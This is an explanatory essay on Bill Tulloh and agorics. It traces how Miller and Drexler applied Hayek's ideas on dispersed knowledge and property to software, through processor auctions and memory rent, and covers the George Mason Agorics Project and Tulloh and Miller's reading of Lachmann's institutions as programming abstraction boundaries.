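# Bill Tulloh and agorics: Austrian economics applied to computing

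## What are agoric systems, and what do they take from Hayek?

Agorics applies economic ideas about markets, property and knowledge to software design, and uses software to think about economies. Bill Tulloh, an economist who has written on the subject for decades, cofounded the software company Agoric, according to Liberty Fund's *Bill Tulloh*. His work builds on three papers that the computer scientists Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler published in 1988. Tulloh brought the papers to his teacher, the economist Don Lavoie, while still a student.

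Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should own, price and trade the resources of the computers they run on. They called such software an agoric system, from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and market. Much of their reasoning came from Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an economist of the Austrian school, and the proposal is hard to follow without his account of what markets do.

### Dispersed knowledge and the planning dispute

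In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that knowledge is dispersed among separate people in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. No one mind ever holds all the facts about what people want and what means they have, so finding the best use of those means is not the problem of logic it would be if one did. A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing of openings that soon close. People can't simply report such things to a central office as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in place or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

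Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" changed the terms of a long dispute over central planning. Hayek held that both sides wanted planning but disagreed about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan separately. He thought the better arrangement was whichever made fuller use of existing knowledge. If decisions are left to people on the spot, they can use their local knowledge quickly, but they know little about the rest of the economy and somehow have to fit their decisions into it.

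Prices help people adjust to events they know nothing about. Suppose that a source of tin fails, or that somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes more expensive, and its users use less of it without needing to know which event occurred or where. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then change as well, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system, but he noted that it is imperfect and works less well as prices become more rigid.

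The result is an example of spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many separate actions under general rules, without anyone designing it. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) gives crystals and human languages as other examples. Miller and Drexler took this idea from Hayek's social theory, and they hoped that software, too, could grow more capable than anything a programmer could plan. Hayek had also written a book on the nervous system, *The Sensory Order*, which drew some interest from early researchers in artificial intelligence, but *Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) points out that Miller and Drexler made no use of it.

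### Property inside a computer

The first programs were small enough for one person to plan. As programs grew, one part would alter data that another part relied on, and the whole program would fail in unexpected ways. Programmers responded by dividing programs into objects. An object holds its own data and acts only in response to messages, and other parts of the program can reach that data only through the object. Programmers call this rule encapsulation.

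In *Markets and Computation*, the main paper of the three, Miller and Drexler rewrite a passage in which Hayek explains why the law gives each person a known area in which to make their own decisions. They replace the people with software objects, and the passage still makes sense. They conclude that computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights". Property rights let an owner make plans without asking what everybody else intends, and protecting data from other people's code does the same for a programmer.

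Encapsulation did not yet cover processor time and memory, however. Operating systems still allocated these by a general rule, as Hayek's planning board would. One common rule, round-robin scheduling, gives every running process an equal turn. Two processes would each get half the processor time. If one of them then started nine copies of itself, it and its copies would get ten of every eleven turns. *Markets and Computation* treats this as a tragedy of the commons, in which users exhaust a shared resource because part of the harm each one causes falls on the others.

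The proposal therefore extends ownership to the machine itself. The owners of processors and storage charge objects for using them. Each object passes the cost on to whichever object uses its services, and may add a royalty for its author. A human user pays at the end of the chain. Here, "charge" and "pay" mean only that code moves units of account from one balance to another. If one person owns both the machine and the programs, the money returns to that person and nobody is poorer. The accounting adds some overhead, but it gives the owner information about what each activity costs.

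An object can use price information without any view of the whole system. For example, a program that has computed an answer it may need again should keep the answer in memory as long as the rent is lower than the cost of recomputing it multiplied by the rate of requests for it. When memory becomes scarce, the rent rises and programs discard the least useful answers first, much as people give up marginal uses of tin in Hayek's example.

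Few programmers would want to write bargaining code for every object, so objects can delegate bidding, negotiating and choosing suppliers to separate programs called "business agents". The programming environment would provide standard agents by default. Miller and Drexler thought simple agents might suffice. In laboratory auctions, people who could only bid and accept had quickly arrived at the prices that theory predicts, and Spencer Star had obtained comparable efficiency from software traders with simple decision rules.

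In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate so well, and answered that every market transaction has costs. The same holds in a computer, where accounting for a very small task may take more computation than the task itself. Miller and Drexler therefore did not want a market in everything, and expected small objects to group into "firms" that trade only with the outside.

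Computational markets also have some advantages over human ones. A legal system catches and punishes some thieves after the event, whereas encapsulation can make theft impossible, though how far this protects programs that deal with strangers is a separate question. Miller and Drexler call many of their claims about such markets initial hypotheses, to be tested by running a system and opening it to outsiders.

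### The processor auction

The third paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller 1988), contains the most concrete designs. It begins with a problem in selling processor time. A process must be running to raise its bid, but it cannot run until its bid has won. If the going price stays above its first bid, it will never run.

They solve this by having the auction house raise the bids. A process enters with an initial bid and a rate of increase, as if stepping on to an escalator. At the start of each time slice, the house runs the process with the highest bid and charges it the amount of the second-highest bid. Under this second-price rule, a bidder gains nothing by guessing what others will offer, and its best strategy is to bid what the time is worth to it.

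In an invented example, job A enters with a bid of 10 that rises by 1 per tick, and job B enters with a bid of 4 that rises by 3. If they were the only bidders, A would run at once and pay 4, so suppose that urgent jobs with fixed bids of 20 occupy the processor until the end of tick 3.

| Tick | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |

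The urgent jobs are finished by tick 4. B then wins with a bid of 16 and pays 14, which is A's bid. If the processor had come free at tick 2, A would have won with 12 and paid 10. With the two numbers in its bid, B could show that it could wait at first but that its need was growing faster, which it could not have done with a fixed priority.

Two further rules ensure that a process with enough money eventually runs. The house caps initial bids and limits how fast an escalator can rise. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has passed the cap, no new bid can get ahead of it, and only a finite number of earlier bids remain to be served. A process can also estimate its share of processor time. If the price of a slice is steady at P, and the process returns after each run with a bid that starts at zero and rises by R per slice, it receives about R/P of the processor's time, or about a tenth when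 P is 30 and R is 3.

By default, every process would place a zero bid on the fastest escalator. Drexler and Miller observe that if all of them do so, the auction becomes a round-robin scheduler. This is a sensible starting point, since the market works like a familiar scheduler until somebody has a reason to bid differently. The auction can improve on that only if bids reflect real knowledge about urgency.

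### Rent for memory

Most systems include a "garbage collector" that finds data running programs no longer need and frees the space. It usually checks whether anything still refers to an object. That test is hard to apply when objects on different companies' machines refer to one another in a loop. Each company keeps its object because something outside refers to it, even though no one needs the loop. Moving all the objects to one machine would reveal that the loop is unused, but it would also expose each company's data to the others.

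Charging rent clears abandoned objects from storage without anyone needing to look inside them. Landlords charge for storage at a price set by auction. An object that others rely on covers its rent by charging them usage fees, or retainer fees if they seldom call on it. Objects in an abandoned loop can collect fees only from each other, so they eventually run out of money for rent, and each landlord evicts its own tenant.

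Charging objects rent for storage is arguably the most original idea in the three papers, but it is less finished than the auction. When several clients need the same object, each would prefer that the others pay to keep it, and if they split the cost equally, two of them can pay less by going through a middleman and counting as one. Drexler and Miller propose treating these payments, called retainers, as an investment to be repaid by a surcharge on later use. The surcharge then depends on a forecast of use, and clients may have reason to misreport their plans. Rent can also make storage less reliable than it is under a conventional garbage collector, which is supposed never to delete data that somebody still needs. An object short of rent sends its clients an urgent request for money, and if the money arrives too late, the landlord deletes the object even though it is still needed.

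### Do markets allocate better than central control?

One can defend human markets on grounds of liberty, whether or not they are efficient. Miller and Drexler saw no such argument for simple programs, so the case for agoric systems has to depend on performance.

Early evidence came from Michael Wellman, who in 1993 introduced "market-oriented programming", which solves an allocation problem by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy. (Wellman notes that Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and Tulloh had used the same phrase for real markets in software components.) His system, WALRAS, runs a separate auction for each good. Agents submit bids stating how much they would buy or sell at each price, and the auction finds the price at which supply equals demand. The agents then revise their bids for other goods, and the process repeats until the bids and prices stop changing.

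Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* uses a small transport network as its main example. Two shippers must each move 10 units of cargo, in opposite directions, and their possible routes share one link, which becomes more expensive as traffic grows. In the first version, the shippers split the cost of each link in proportion to use, and the market settled at a total cost of 1,143, against a minimum of 1,136. Each shipper paid the average cost of the shared link, about 16 per unit, although one more unit would have added about 28 to the total. Wellman then added "carriers", agents that owned the links and charged the cost of carrying one more unit, and the market reached the minimum.

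Though the gap is small, under one per cent, the reason for it matters. Prices guided the shippers in both versions, but the first version's prices were wrong. The repair also relied on Wellman programming the carriers to take prices as given, which designers of real markets cannot do. Each link had a single carrier, which in an open market could have exploited its monopoly. A distributed method that Gallager published in 1977, without mentioning markets, already solved the problem. Wellman offered his example to demonstrate an approach.

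A study of air conditioning provided a sharper comparison. Bernardo Huberman, who had edited the volume containing the 1988 papers, and Scott Clearwater built a market in which offices traded cold air, and reported that it outperformed conventional control. Ygge and Akkermans rebuilt that market in simulation in the late 1990s, work reported in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011). They modelled 100 offices along one air pipe, with too little cold air for all, so that offices near the end went short. Like Huberman and Clearwater, they measured how unevenly the offices departed from their target temperatures.

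The Huberman–Clearwater market did at least ten times better than ordinary controllers that each monitored only their own office. Ygge and Akkermans then tested parts of the market to find out why. Removing the money made no difference, and neither did fixing the bid prices. Removing the auction altogether improved the score about tenfold, though they call this result pathological because the score ignored the average temperature, so offices could do well by throwing cold air away. The market had beaten the ordinary controllers because its agents all knew the average temperature and average target for the whole building before bidding, and the controllers did not. When Ygge and Akkermans gave a conventional controller the same averages, it beat the market by roughly a factor of ten.

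Ygge and Akkermans also designed a second market, in which each office used only its own data and told an auctioneer how much cooling it would take at each price. This market performed exactly as well as the controller with building-wide data. To see why for identical offices, let an office want a change φ in its cooling, and let its loss be α² times the square of the difference between φ and the change it gets. At a price p it will ask for φ − p/(2α²). Since cold air is only being moved around, the changes must add up to zero, so p/(2α²) must equal the average of φ over all the offices. Each office therefore receives the change it wanted minus the average, which is the same rule the controller applies.

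As Hayek described, the price gives each office the one fact it needs about the rest of the building, and no office has to report its temperature. The proof assumes that offices do not try to influence the price and that no valve has reached its limits. Under those conditions, the market does as well as a fully informed central controller, but no better. Its advantage is that nobody has to gather the information first. This helps a great deal when the information is hard to collect or its owners will not share it, but very little when a few cheap sensors would do.

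There is a related gap in Hayek's own politics. In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept his picture of the market as a system for processing dispersed information, but argue that his preference for largely unregulated markets does not follow from it. Wellman's network is a small example. Prices reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay, and neither shipper had to pay for the congestion it imposed on the other. A follower of Hayek could answer that the solution was to add an owner, which means more property rather than less. That is fair, but a programmer outside the market had to notice that an owner was missing.

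### Markets for computing in 2025 and 2026

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest working example, a market that Google uses to allocate several hundred thousand of the specialised chips on which it trains AI models. Planners used to assign chips to business units and teams every quarter or half-year. Teams now hold credits, an automated program bids on their behalf, and the market sets a new price for each type of chip about once a minute. The justification is close to the argument of Hayek's 1945 essay. Company-level planners know the business goals but not how urgent or flexible each job is, while engineers know their own jobs but not how those jobs rank against everyone else's.

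Central administrators still decide how many credits each team receives and how much weight each business unit carries, and they can create more credits for a team they wish to favour. Prices then determine how the chips are allocated. This combination of central budgets and market prices is older than agorics. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1 computer in which users received different amounts of money according to the importance of their projects. Sivan and colleagues prove that a simplified model of their market, with a single resource, is efficient in the sense that no team could gain without another losing.

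*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, posted in 2025 but reporting much older work, describes an earlier internal market. Teams bid in an auction that started from reserve prices based on how busy each pool of machines was. One reported advantage was that a team could see which resource was cheap and redesign its software to use more of it. Both systems trade large blocks of computing, which is far from having subroutines pay each other rent. Coase's reasoning suggests that markets would appear first for such large blocks, because the cost of holding an auction for them is relatively small.

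Public clouds, where customers and operators are strangers with separate interests, have changed less. Harith and Kaufmann (2026) write in *LaissezCloud* that these services still offer a rigid choice between on-demand machines and "spot" machines, which the operator may take back at any time. In their experimental alternative, a customer keeps a machine only while willing to outbid everyone else, and pays the highest losing bid, much as in the 1988 auction. The customer's software turns a job's needs into bids, the role Miller and Drexler gave to business agents. It can keep a machine until the job has saved its progress and then release it. Under heavy demand, jobs lost 8 to 23 per cent less performance than under the two existing schemes.

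Sellers may have little reason to change how they charge. In *Agora*, McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025) studied a simpler reform with no auction, in which customers pay for the parts of a chip they use instead of the hours they rent it. The typical provider lost revenue when its set of customers was fixed. The change paid off in 86 per cent of cases where the provider served 15 to 30 per cent of its potential market, because lower bills brought in people whom the flat rate had priced out. It paid off in only 10 per cent of cases where the provider already served more than 60 per cent.

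## How did Tulloh and the Agorics Project bring computing to economists?

Miller and Drexler had used economics to improve software. In 1989 a group at George Mason University, in Virginia, set out to improve economics by studying software. Lavoie explained how this came about in a prefatory note to *High-Tech Hayekians*, an article he published in 1990 with his students Tulloh and Howard Baetjer.

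According to the note, Phil Salin, an economist and entrepreneur, introduced Miller and Drexler to Hayek's work. Tulloh later found the papers Miller and Drexler had written under Hayek's influence and showed them to Lavoie. In August 1989 Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh visited Palo Alto, California. The next month they and other economists began meeting with graduate students from George Mason's artificial intelligence laboratory and called the group the Agorics Project.

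Lavoie had the background to understand the papers. Boettke (2023), in *Don Lavoie*, recalls that his former teacher had a degree in computer science, had worked as a programmer, and had got a computer to imitate Bach, but not jazz. Between 1986 and 1990 Lavoie also wrote several papers against the idea that a powerful computer could plan an economy. He argued that the knowledge a planner needs arises only as people trade and compete in particular circumstances, so a computer could not collect it without a market.

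Lavoie wrote that Tulloh had found most of the computing literature for *High-Tech Hayekians* and written nearly all of its annotated bibliography, while Lavoie and Baetjer had put together most of the main text. Few economists read computer science journals, and the article's argument depended on the work Tulloh found in them.

### Topics for economists

The authors practised what their university called market process economics, the branch of the Austrian school that studies how markets discover and use knowledge over time. *High-Tech Hayekians* mainly listed research that such economists might do in five areas.

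One was software as capital. Economists often treat capital as a sum of money, but Austrian economists pay more attention to particular tools, which embody what their makers knew and are useful only in combination with other tools. Software fits this description well. A payroll program contains much of what an accountant knows about wages and tax, and a firm can use it without employing anyone who knows these things. The program also has to work with other programs, so when those change, the firm may have to replace it even though it hasn't physically worn out.

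Another was hypertext, or documents whose passages link to one another. The World Wide Web was not yet public, but Miller had been working since the 1970s on Xanadu, Ted Nelson's plan for a worldwide hypertext publishing system. Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh were interested in hypertext's effect on the growth of knowledge. If a critic can attach a reply to the passage it disputes, later readers will find the two together, and a mistaken claim should not survive as long.

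Lavoie kept working on hypertext for the rest of his life. The list of his writings that Tulloh compiled for *Humane Economics* (High, 2017) includes a 1999 paper with Nelson on software for annotating shared readings. In May 2001, the year he died, he had a paper on hypertext and entrepreneurship ready for a conference in Pisa.

The authors also thought that economists could learn about coordination from the history of programming. Plan coordination, the fitting together of plans that different people made separately, is hard to study in a whole economy because nobody can rerun it under different rules. Programmers, however, have written similar programs in many ways and seen which ones became unmanageable. An economist can treat their move to object-oriented programming as a record of people discovering the limits of central planning for practical reasons, mostly without reading any economics.

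In 1991 the three authors presented this comparison to programmers. *Coping with Complexity*, a three-page article in a publication on object-oriented technology, related object-oriented programming to the economists' critique of central planning. A lead programmer who tries to specify every part of a large system is in much the same position as a planner who tries to direct every factory.

The Agorics Project had set out to help economists, but most of the later joint work in Tulloh's list was for people in software. It includes a paper for a workshop on reusing code, another submitted to a programming conference in Bratislava, and a 1993 report with the economist Richard Langlois on building programs from ready-made components. Lavoie addressed economists again in "Austrian Models?", a 1994 chapter on evolutionary computation, but he wrote that one alone. Programmers could immediately use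 advice about dividing up large systems, whereas economists would have had to learn a new field before they could do much with the programme of 1990.

### Simulating the origin of money

Standard economic models usually describe equilibrium, the state in which everybody's plans already fit together. Market process economists want to know how the plans come to fit. Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh thought simulations might help if economists used them as thought experiments. A programmer would write rules for artificial traders, choose the institutions under which they trade, and run the program without knowing what would happen. Seagren (2010), in *Examining Social Processes with Agent-Based Models*, quotes Lavoie and his colleagues as saying that the end results would matter less than "how the process works".

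The origin of money was a natural test. Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school, explained in the nineteenth century how money could arise without anybody inventing it. Under barter, a fisherman who wants shoes must find a shoemaker who wants fish. He may do better accepting something he has no use for, such as salt, if he expects other people to accept it in trade. Each person who does this makes salt easier to trade, until nearly everybody accepts it.

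A made-up example shows what a program would have to reproduce. Suppose there are ten equally common goods, and each trader makes one, wants another and meets partners at random. A fisherman who wants shoes can barter only with someone who has shoes and wants fish, which happens about once in 100 meetings. If everybody accepts salt, he needs about 10 meetings to sell his fish for salt and another 10 to buy shoes. If only a share *a* of shoemakers accept salt, but people who want fish can always pay in it, the total becomes 10 + 10/*a*, which is less than 100 when *a* is greater than one in nine. Traders do better to barter when the share is below that, but above it self-interest leads more of them to accept salt, and its use spreads.

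*High-Tech Hayekians* discusses two attempts to reproduce Menger's process on a computer but expresses doubt about how much such simulations could achieve. It says only that they "might prove" close enough to real processes to help economic theory, and that they might at least clarify ideas economists already had. One reason for caution is that, in the salt example, whether money appears depends on how many traders accept salt at the start, and the programmer chooses that number. A simulation that produces money shows that Menger's process can work, but not that money actually arose that way.

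Economists now call such programs agent-based models, and Seagren lists the 1990 article as an early sign of Austrian interest in them. Others followed slowly. In 2003 Ryan Oprea and Richard Wagner proposed a macroeconomics in which unemployment would emerge from the interactions of people pursuing their own goals. They were puzzled that Austrians had contributed nothing to the mathematical techniques suited to this purpose.

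In 2007 Robert Axtell explained why economists find it hard to make standard models more realistic one step at a time. Those models assume that people are rational and alike, that they do not deal with one another directly, and that the economy is in equilibrium. Once a modeller lets people interact, each has different experiences, so they stop being alike, and the economy leaves equilibrium for at least a while. Simulations need none of these assumptions, because a computer can keep track of thousands of different agents whose behaviour would be too complicated to solve with equations.

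Some Austrians object in principle to simulations. Ludwig von Mises, an older colleague of Hayek's, held that economists should deduce their laws from the fact that people act to remove some felt unease. If the reasoning is valid, the conclusions are certain. A simulation needs much narrower assumptions about how each agent behaves. Seagren admits that if several sets of assumptions produce the same pattern, the choice between them depends partly on the researcher's opinions. He replies that Hayek did not expect exact prediction in complex matters either. Hayek thought that often the best a scientist could do was explain the principle by which a pattern forms, and Seagren thinks simulations can help with that.

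This defence seems reasonable, provided that nobody treats a successful run as a historical finding. But twenty years after *High-Tech Hayekians*, Seagren was still trying to persuade fellow Austrians to take up the method. The 1990 paper was right that economists would find simulation useful for studying processes, but it had much less success in getting Austrians to use it.

### Artificial intelligence as a spontaneous order

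The remaining topic in *High-Tech Hayekians* was the mind, which the authors regarded as another spontaneous order. This led them to take sides in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Many researchers at the time were building expert systems, in which programmers wrote rules based on what specialists told them. Lavoie doubted that this could work in general because much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully state it. He doubted central planning for much the same reason. Boettke writes that Lavoie associated intelligence with learning, creativity and imagination, and preferred "emergent AI", an approach based on neural networks.

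Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh favored learning over hand-written rules, and that approach has since prevailed. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the general design and the training method, but nobody decides what each weight should do, and the networks acquire skills that their makers could not have written down as rules.

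The economic side of the argument gets less support, because these networks do not learn as markets do. In training, a program measures how far the network's output is from what its designers want. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The parts of the network own nothing, charge nothing and have no separate aims to reconcile. There is also no problem of dispersed knowledge for prices to solve, since the training program can read every weight. Like the central controller in Ygge and Akkermans's office building, it needs no market because it already has the data.

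A learning method with an internal market existed in 1990. In John Holland's classifier systems, rules bid for the right to act, and a winning rule paid the rules that had prepared the way for it. If AI had developed along those lines, its success would have been much stronger evidence for agorics. It developed through neural networks instead, which show that a complex order can form without anyone designing its details, but not that such an order needs property or prices.

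Boettke extends Lavoie's argument in a way that is now harder to defend. He says computers excel at chess, where the conditions are fixed, and do badly at football, where conditions keep changing, and he thinks entrepreneurship is more like football. But language models now write software and answer questions that nobody specified in advance, so the lack of fixed conditions is no longer a clear barrier. Lavoie's other argument is easier to defend. If people create economic knowledge by trading, a more capable computer still can't collect it where there is no trade.

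### Later accounts by Tulloh, Miller and Boettke

Tulloh spent much of his later career in business. He was a market manager at AMiX, an early online market for information that Salin had founded, and worked for several software companies as a product manager and director of business development. Liberty Fund adds that he helped Lavoie prepare a 1994 collection of essays by the Austrian economist Ludwig Lachmann, whose theory of institutions became a lasting interest of Tulloh's. According to Agoric's *Founders of Web3*, Miller founded a company called Agorics in 1994 and revived it as Agoric in 2018. Despite the similar names, both companies are distinct from the discussion group at George Mason.

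After Lavoie died at 50, his colleagues and former students held a conference in his memory. Tulloh and Miller's chapter from that conference, *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006), treats his writings as one inquiry into the knowledge problem, the question of how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Others who knew him read his work differently. In a foreword to the 2017 edition of *Humane Economics*, Solomon Stein and Stefanie Haeffele-Balch note that Jack High and Emily Chamlee-Wright saw social learning as the central theme, while Baetjer chose "interplay", which he thought was the source of wealth. Tulloh and Miller's reading gives computing a larger place in Lavoie's work, because if his subject was always the use of dispersed knowledge, his interest in software was part of it.

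Tulloh looked back on the chapter in July 2018, in an online discussion of Lachmann. In Liberty Matters' *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (2018), he conceded that his and Miller's attempt to clarify Lachmann's meaning itself needed clarifying. Six days later, in Liberty Matters' *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018), he linked his own ideas to Lavoie's work on subjectivism, the principle that economics should start from what people themselves believe and want. He also rejected the suggestion that one must choose between the philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer and Alfred Schutz, because Lavoie had learned from both. He did not mention his own part in the events of 1989.

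Miller's account begins earlier. In an interview published by Agoric, he recalls explaining encapsulation to Drexler, who said it was like Hayek's explanation of why property rights are useful. Miller says this moment, more than any other, led to the agoric papers. He does not mention Salin, Lavoie or Tulloh. This need not contradict Lavoie's note, since Drexler must already have known Hayek's argument, possibly through Salin. In addition, the interviewers were asking about the 1988 papers, which Miller and Drexler had finished before the George Mason group existed.

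Boettke leaves out more. He credits Lavoie with drawing attention to the property rights in object-oriented programming and to the new approach to AI, but does not name Tulloh or Baetjer. His essay praises Lavoie as a teacher, so it naturally concentrates on him, but a reader who relied on it would not know that much of this was joint work, or that Lavoie himself had credited Tulloh with finding most of the literature.

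Miller and Boettke also draw different lessons about computers and planning. Boettke repeats Lavoie's point that a planner's computer would lack the necessary knowledge. Miller argues that everybody else will have computers too, which makes the economy more complex and the planner's task harder. One of his interviewers objected that Google had used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the cost of cooling its data centres by 40 per cent. Miller said he did not know the system in detail, but that programs in a data centre had never made their own decisions about temperature, and central control had been poor. He thought even a central planner could do better under those conditions. That may well be right, but it makes his view hard to test, because a planner's success is evidence against it only where decentralised control already worked well.

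In the same interview, Miller gives prices a smaller role than the auctions of 1988 might suggest. He says the important early step is a system of rights that lets people combine separately written pieces of software. Tulloh's interests moved in a similar direction. In their 2006 chapter, he and Miller criticize Austrian economists such as Hayek for concentrating on prices and abstract rules and largely neglecting the shop fronts, standard contracts and particular markets that people deal with every day.

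## How do Tulloh and Miller use programming to explain institutions?

Shops, banks and post offices let people deal with strangers. Ludwig Lachmann (1906–1990), the economist whose essays Tulloh had helped collect, thought that institutions like these keep an economy orderly even though people have different expectations about the future. He had more trouble explaining how an institution could be stable enough for people to plan around and still adapt to changing circumstances. Tulloh and Miller found an answer in the way programmers join separately written pieces of software.

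Tulloh and Miller first gave this explanation in their 2006 chapter, which argued that such institutions are what programmers call abstraction boundaries. Their paper *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order* later worked out the parallel step by step. The paper is undated, but Google's publication list *Mark S. Miller* dates it to 2017 and gives it as forthcoming in a volume on Lachmann's legacy. Tulloh's 2018 essay for Liberty Fund is shorter and has the best example.

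### Lachmann's problem

Lachmann grew up in Germany, joined the economists around Hayek at the London School of Economics in 1933, and later taught in Johannesburg. He insisted that nobody can know the future, so people form different expectations, most of which turn out to be at least partly wrong. A baker ordering flour has to guess what customers and rival bakers will do, while they are guessing about the baker. Prices do not remove this uncertainty, because people have to interpret them. Expensive flour may mean one bad harvest or a lasting shortage. Some critics thought that if Lachmann was right, economists could no longer explain why people's plans ever fit together.

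Liberty Matters' *Lachmann on Varieties of Subjectivism, Expectations-formation, and the Role of Institutions* (2018), an essay by Paul Lewis, defends Lachmann by pointing to his book *The Legacy of Max Weber* (1970), which compares an institution to a signpost that many people use to find their way. Someone posting a letter depends on thousands of postal workers but needs to know only a few things about their work, such as when they collect the mail. Lachmann had already noted in a 1950 lecture that we don't have the same confidence in the mail as we have that the moon will rise, because postal workers can go on strike.

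But if people plan around institutions, any change to an institution may upset their plans, and an institution that never changed would eventually stop being useful. Lachmann addressed this problem by distinguishing fundamental institutions from secondary ones. Fundamental institutions, chiefly property and contract, hardly change. Secondary institutions, such as banks and post offices, depend on them and change often, because freedom of contract lets people invent new arrangements. He added that people can "widen" an existing institution to serve new interests without disturbing those who already use it, and that the law can forbid changes that would threaten the whole order. In 1979 he compared the institutional order to an array of hinges, which stay in place while the parts attached to them move within limits.

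Tulloh and Miller thought Lachmann had made much progress but had not arrived at a single theory. The hinge is a good image, but it leaves open which features of a bank or a post office have to stay fixed.

### From dividing programs to joining them

Economists had already taken one idea about complex systems from Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and computer science. Simon told a parable of two watchmakers. Tempus builds each watch piece by piece and has to start again after every interruption. Hora builds small, stable units and then joins them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Suppose a watch has 100 parts and each step has a one-in-twenty chance of being interrupted. Tempus will need about 3,360 steps on average to finish a watch, while Hora, who makes ten units of ten parts and then joins them, will need about 150.

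The parable explains why dividing a complicated thing into modules is useful. However, Hora's units can be used only in his watch. Programmers who divided their programs this way found the modules hard to combine into anything else and hard to adapt when a customer wanted something new. They needed a method for both separating and joining modules. Tulloh and Miller describe the method as four steps, each with a counterpart in the economy.

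Decomposition splits a large program into smaller tasks, much as the division of labour splits bread-making among farmers, millers and bakers. It does not stop the tasks from interfering with one another. Two bakers who have divided their work may still both plan to use the same oven at six in the morning.

Encapsulation, which Miller and Drexler compared to property in 1988, prevents the collision. A baker who owns the oven can count on it being free at six.

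Economists had mostly overlooked the step of abstraction. An abstraction boundary is a stable interface between a client and a provider. It fixes what the provider will supply, but leaves out why the client wants it and how the provider will supply it. Tulloh and Miller claim that secondary institutions are boundaries of this kind. In *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, the slides for a talk, Miller and Tulloh (2017) compare a parcel service with a stack, a common software tool that holds a pile of data from which the last item added is the first to come off.

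| | In a program | In a parcel service |
|---|---|---|
| Why the client wants it | Reading a formula; running a calculator | Sending Dad a gift; sending something for repair |
| What the interface promises | A stack | Package delivery |
| How the provider does it | A linked list; a numbered array | A plane; a truck |

The top row illustrates reuse. Once a programmer has written the stack, others can use it for purposes its author never considered. The bottom row illustrates polymorphism, in which different providers fulfill the same promise in different ways. A carrier can replace its trucks with planes, or a customer can change carriers, without explaining the change to the other. Lachmann came close to the idea of reuse in his work on capital, where he observed that a machine or a building usually has several possible uses. He had less to say about the different ways a single promise can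 be fulfilled.

The last step, composition, combines the pieces, and its economic counterpart is plan coordination. Programmers make assumptions about how other programs will behave. If two programmers' assumptions conflict, the error may appear only when their programs run together, just as the bakers may discover their conflict only when they reach the oven. A thin interface reduces the number of assumptions that have to agree. Tulloh and Miller do not expect programs or economic plans ever to fit together perfectly.

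Programmers also have a precise version of what Lachmann called widening. A subtype is an interface that guarantees everything an older one does and adds more. Overnight package delivery is a subtype of package delivery, so a customer who only needs a parcel to arrive can use the overnight service without changing any plans. Unlike Lachmann's term, this definition provides a test for whether a change counts as widening. A post office widens its service if it adds tracking, but not if it starts refusing letters without a postcode, because letters that used to arrive would now be returned.

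### Claire's birthday card

In Liberty Matters, Tulloh explained the idea without programming. Claire wants to send her mother a birthday card and cannot deliver it herself. By luck she meets Paul, who specializes in carrying birthday cards from Claire to Claire's mother. Their plans fit perfectly, but only in this one case. If Claire decides to write to her sister, or if Paul serves only Alice's mother, both plans fail.

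A post office's interface leaves the sender, envelope and address blank for anyone to fill in. A town of 1,000 people has 999,000 possible pairings of a sender with a different recipient. Arrangements like Paul's would have to cover each pairing separately, whereas the post office covers them all with one set of terms, including letters nobody has yet thought of writing. The post office gains as much freedom as Claire does, because her plan doesn't specify how it sorts letters, by hand or by machine, or which routes it uses.

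The example also helps with a problem that the economist Mario Rizzo raised in the discussion following Lewin's (2018) opening essay in *Ludwig Lachmann*. Rizzo warned that a loose definition would turn every regular habit into an institution. If Mary buys beef, pork and lamb from the butcher every week, is she an institution? Tulloh's distinction suggests an answer, though he did not apply it to her. Mary's weekly order is like Paul's service because it connects two particular people for one purpose, while the butcher's counter is like the post office because anybody may ask for any cut at the posted price.

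Paul's service looks more fragile in the example than it would be in real life. Software written to carry one kind of message will fail if it receives another, but Paul could listen to Claire and agree to visit her sister instead. The real problem with relying on Paul is the cost of finding him and making a new bargain for every card, which is much the same cost that Coase used to explain firms.

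Programs and people also differ in how they plan. In 1994 David Prychitko criticised Lachmann for making "the plan" his basic unit of analysis. Tulloh and Miller accept in a footnote that the concept leaves many questions open, but reply that Lachmann seems to have known about many of the difficulties. They also cite Lucy Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Action*, in which she argues that people use plans as rough guides and work out what to do as they go along. This is a more serious problem for Tulloh and Miller than their footnote suggests, because a program is a complete plan that somebody wrote before it ran, while people improvise much of what they do. A postal worker who puzzles out a badly written address, for example, is coordinating with the sender in a way that no interface provides for. The analogy explains how institutions reduce the need for such improvisation, but it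 explains little about the improvisation itself.

### Are institutions the rules of the game?

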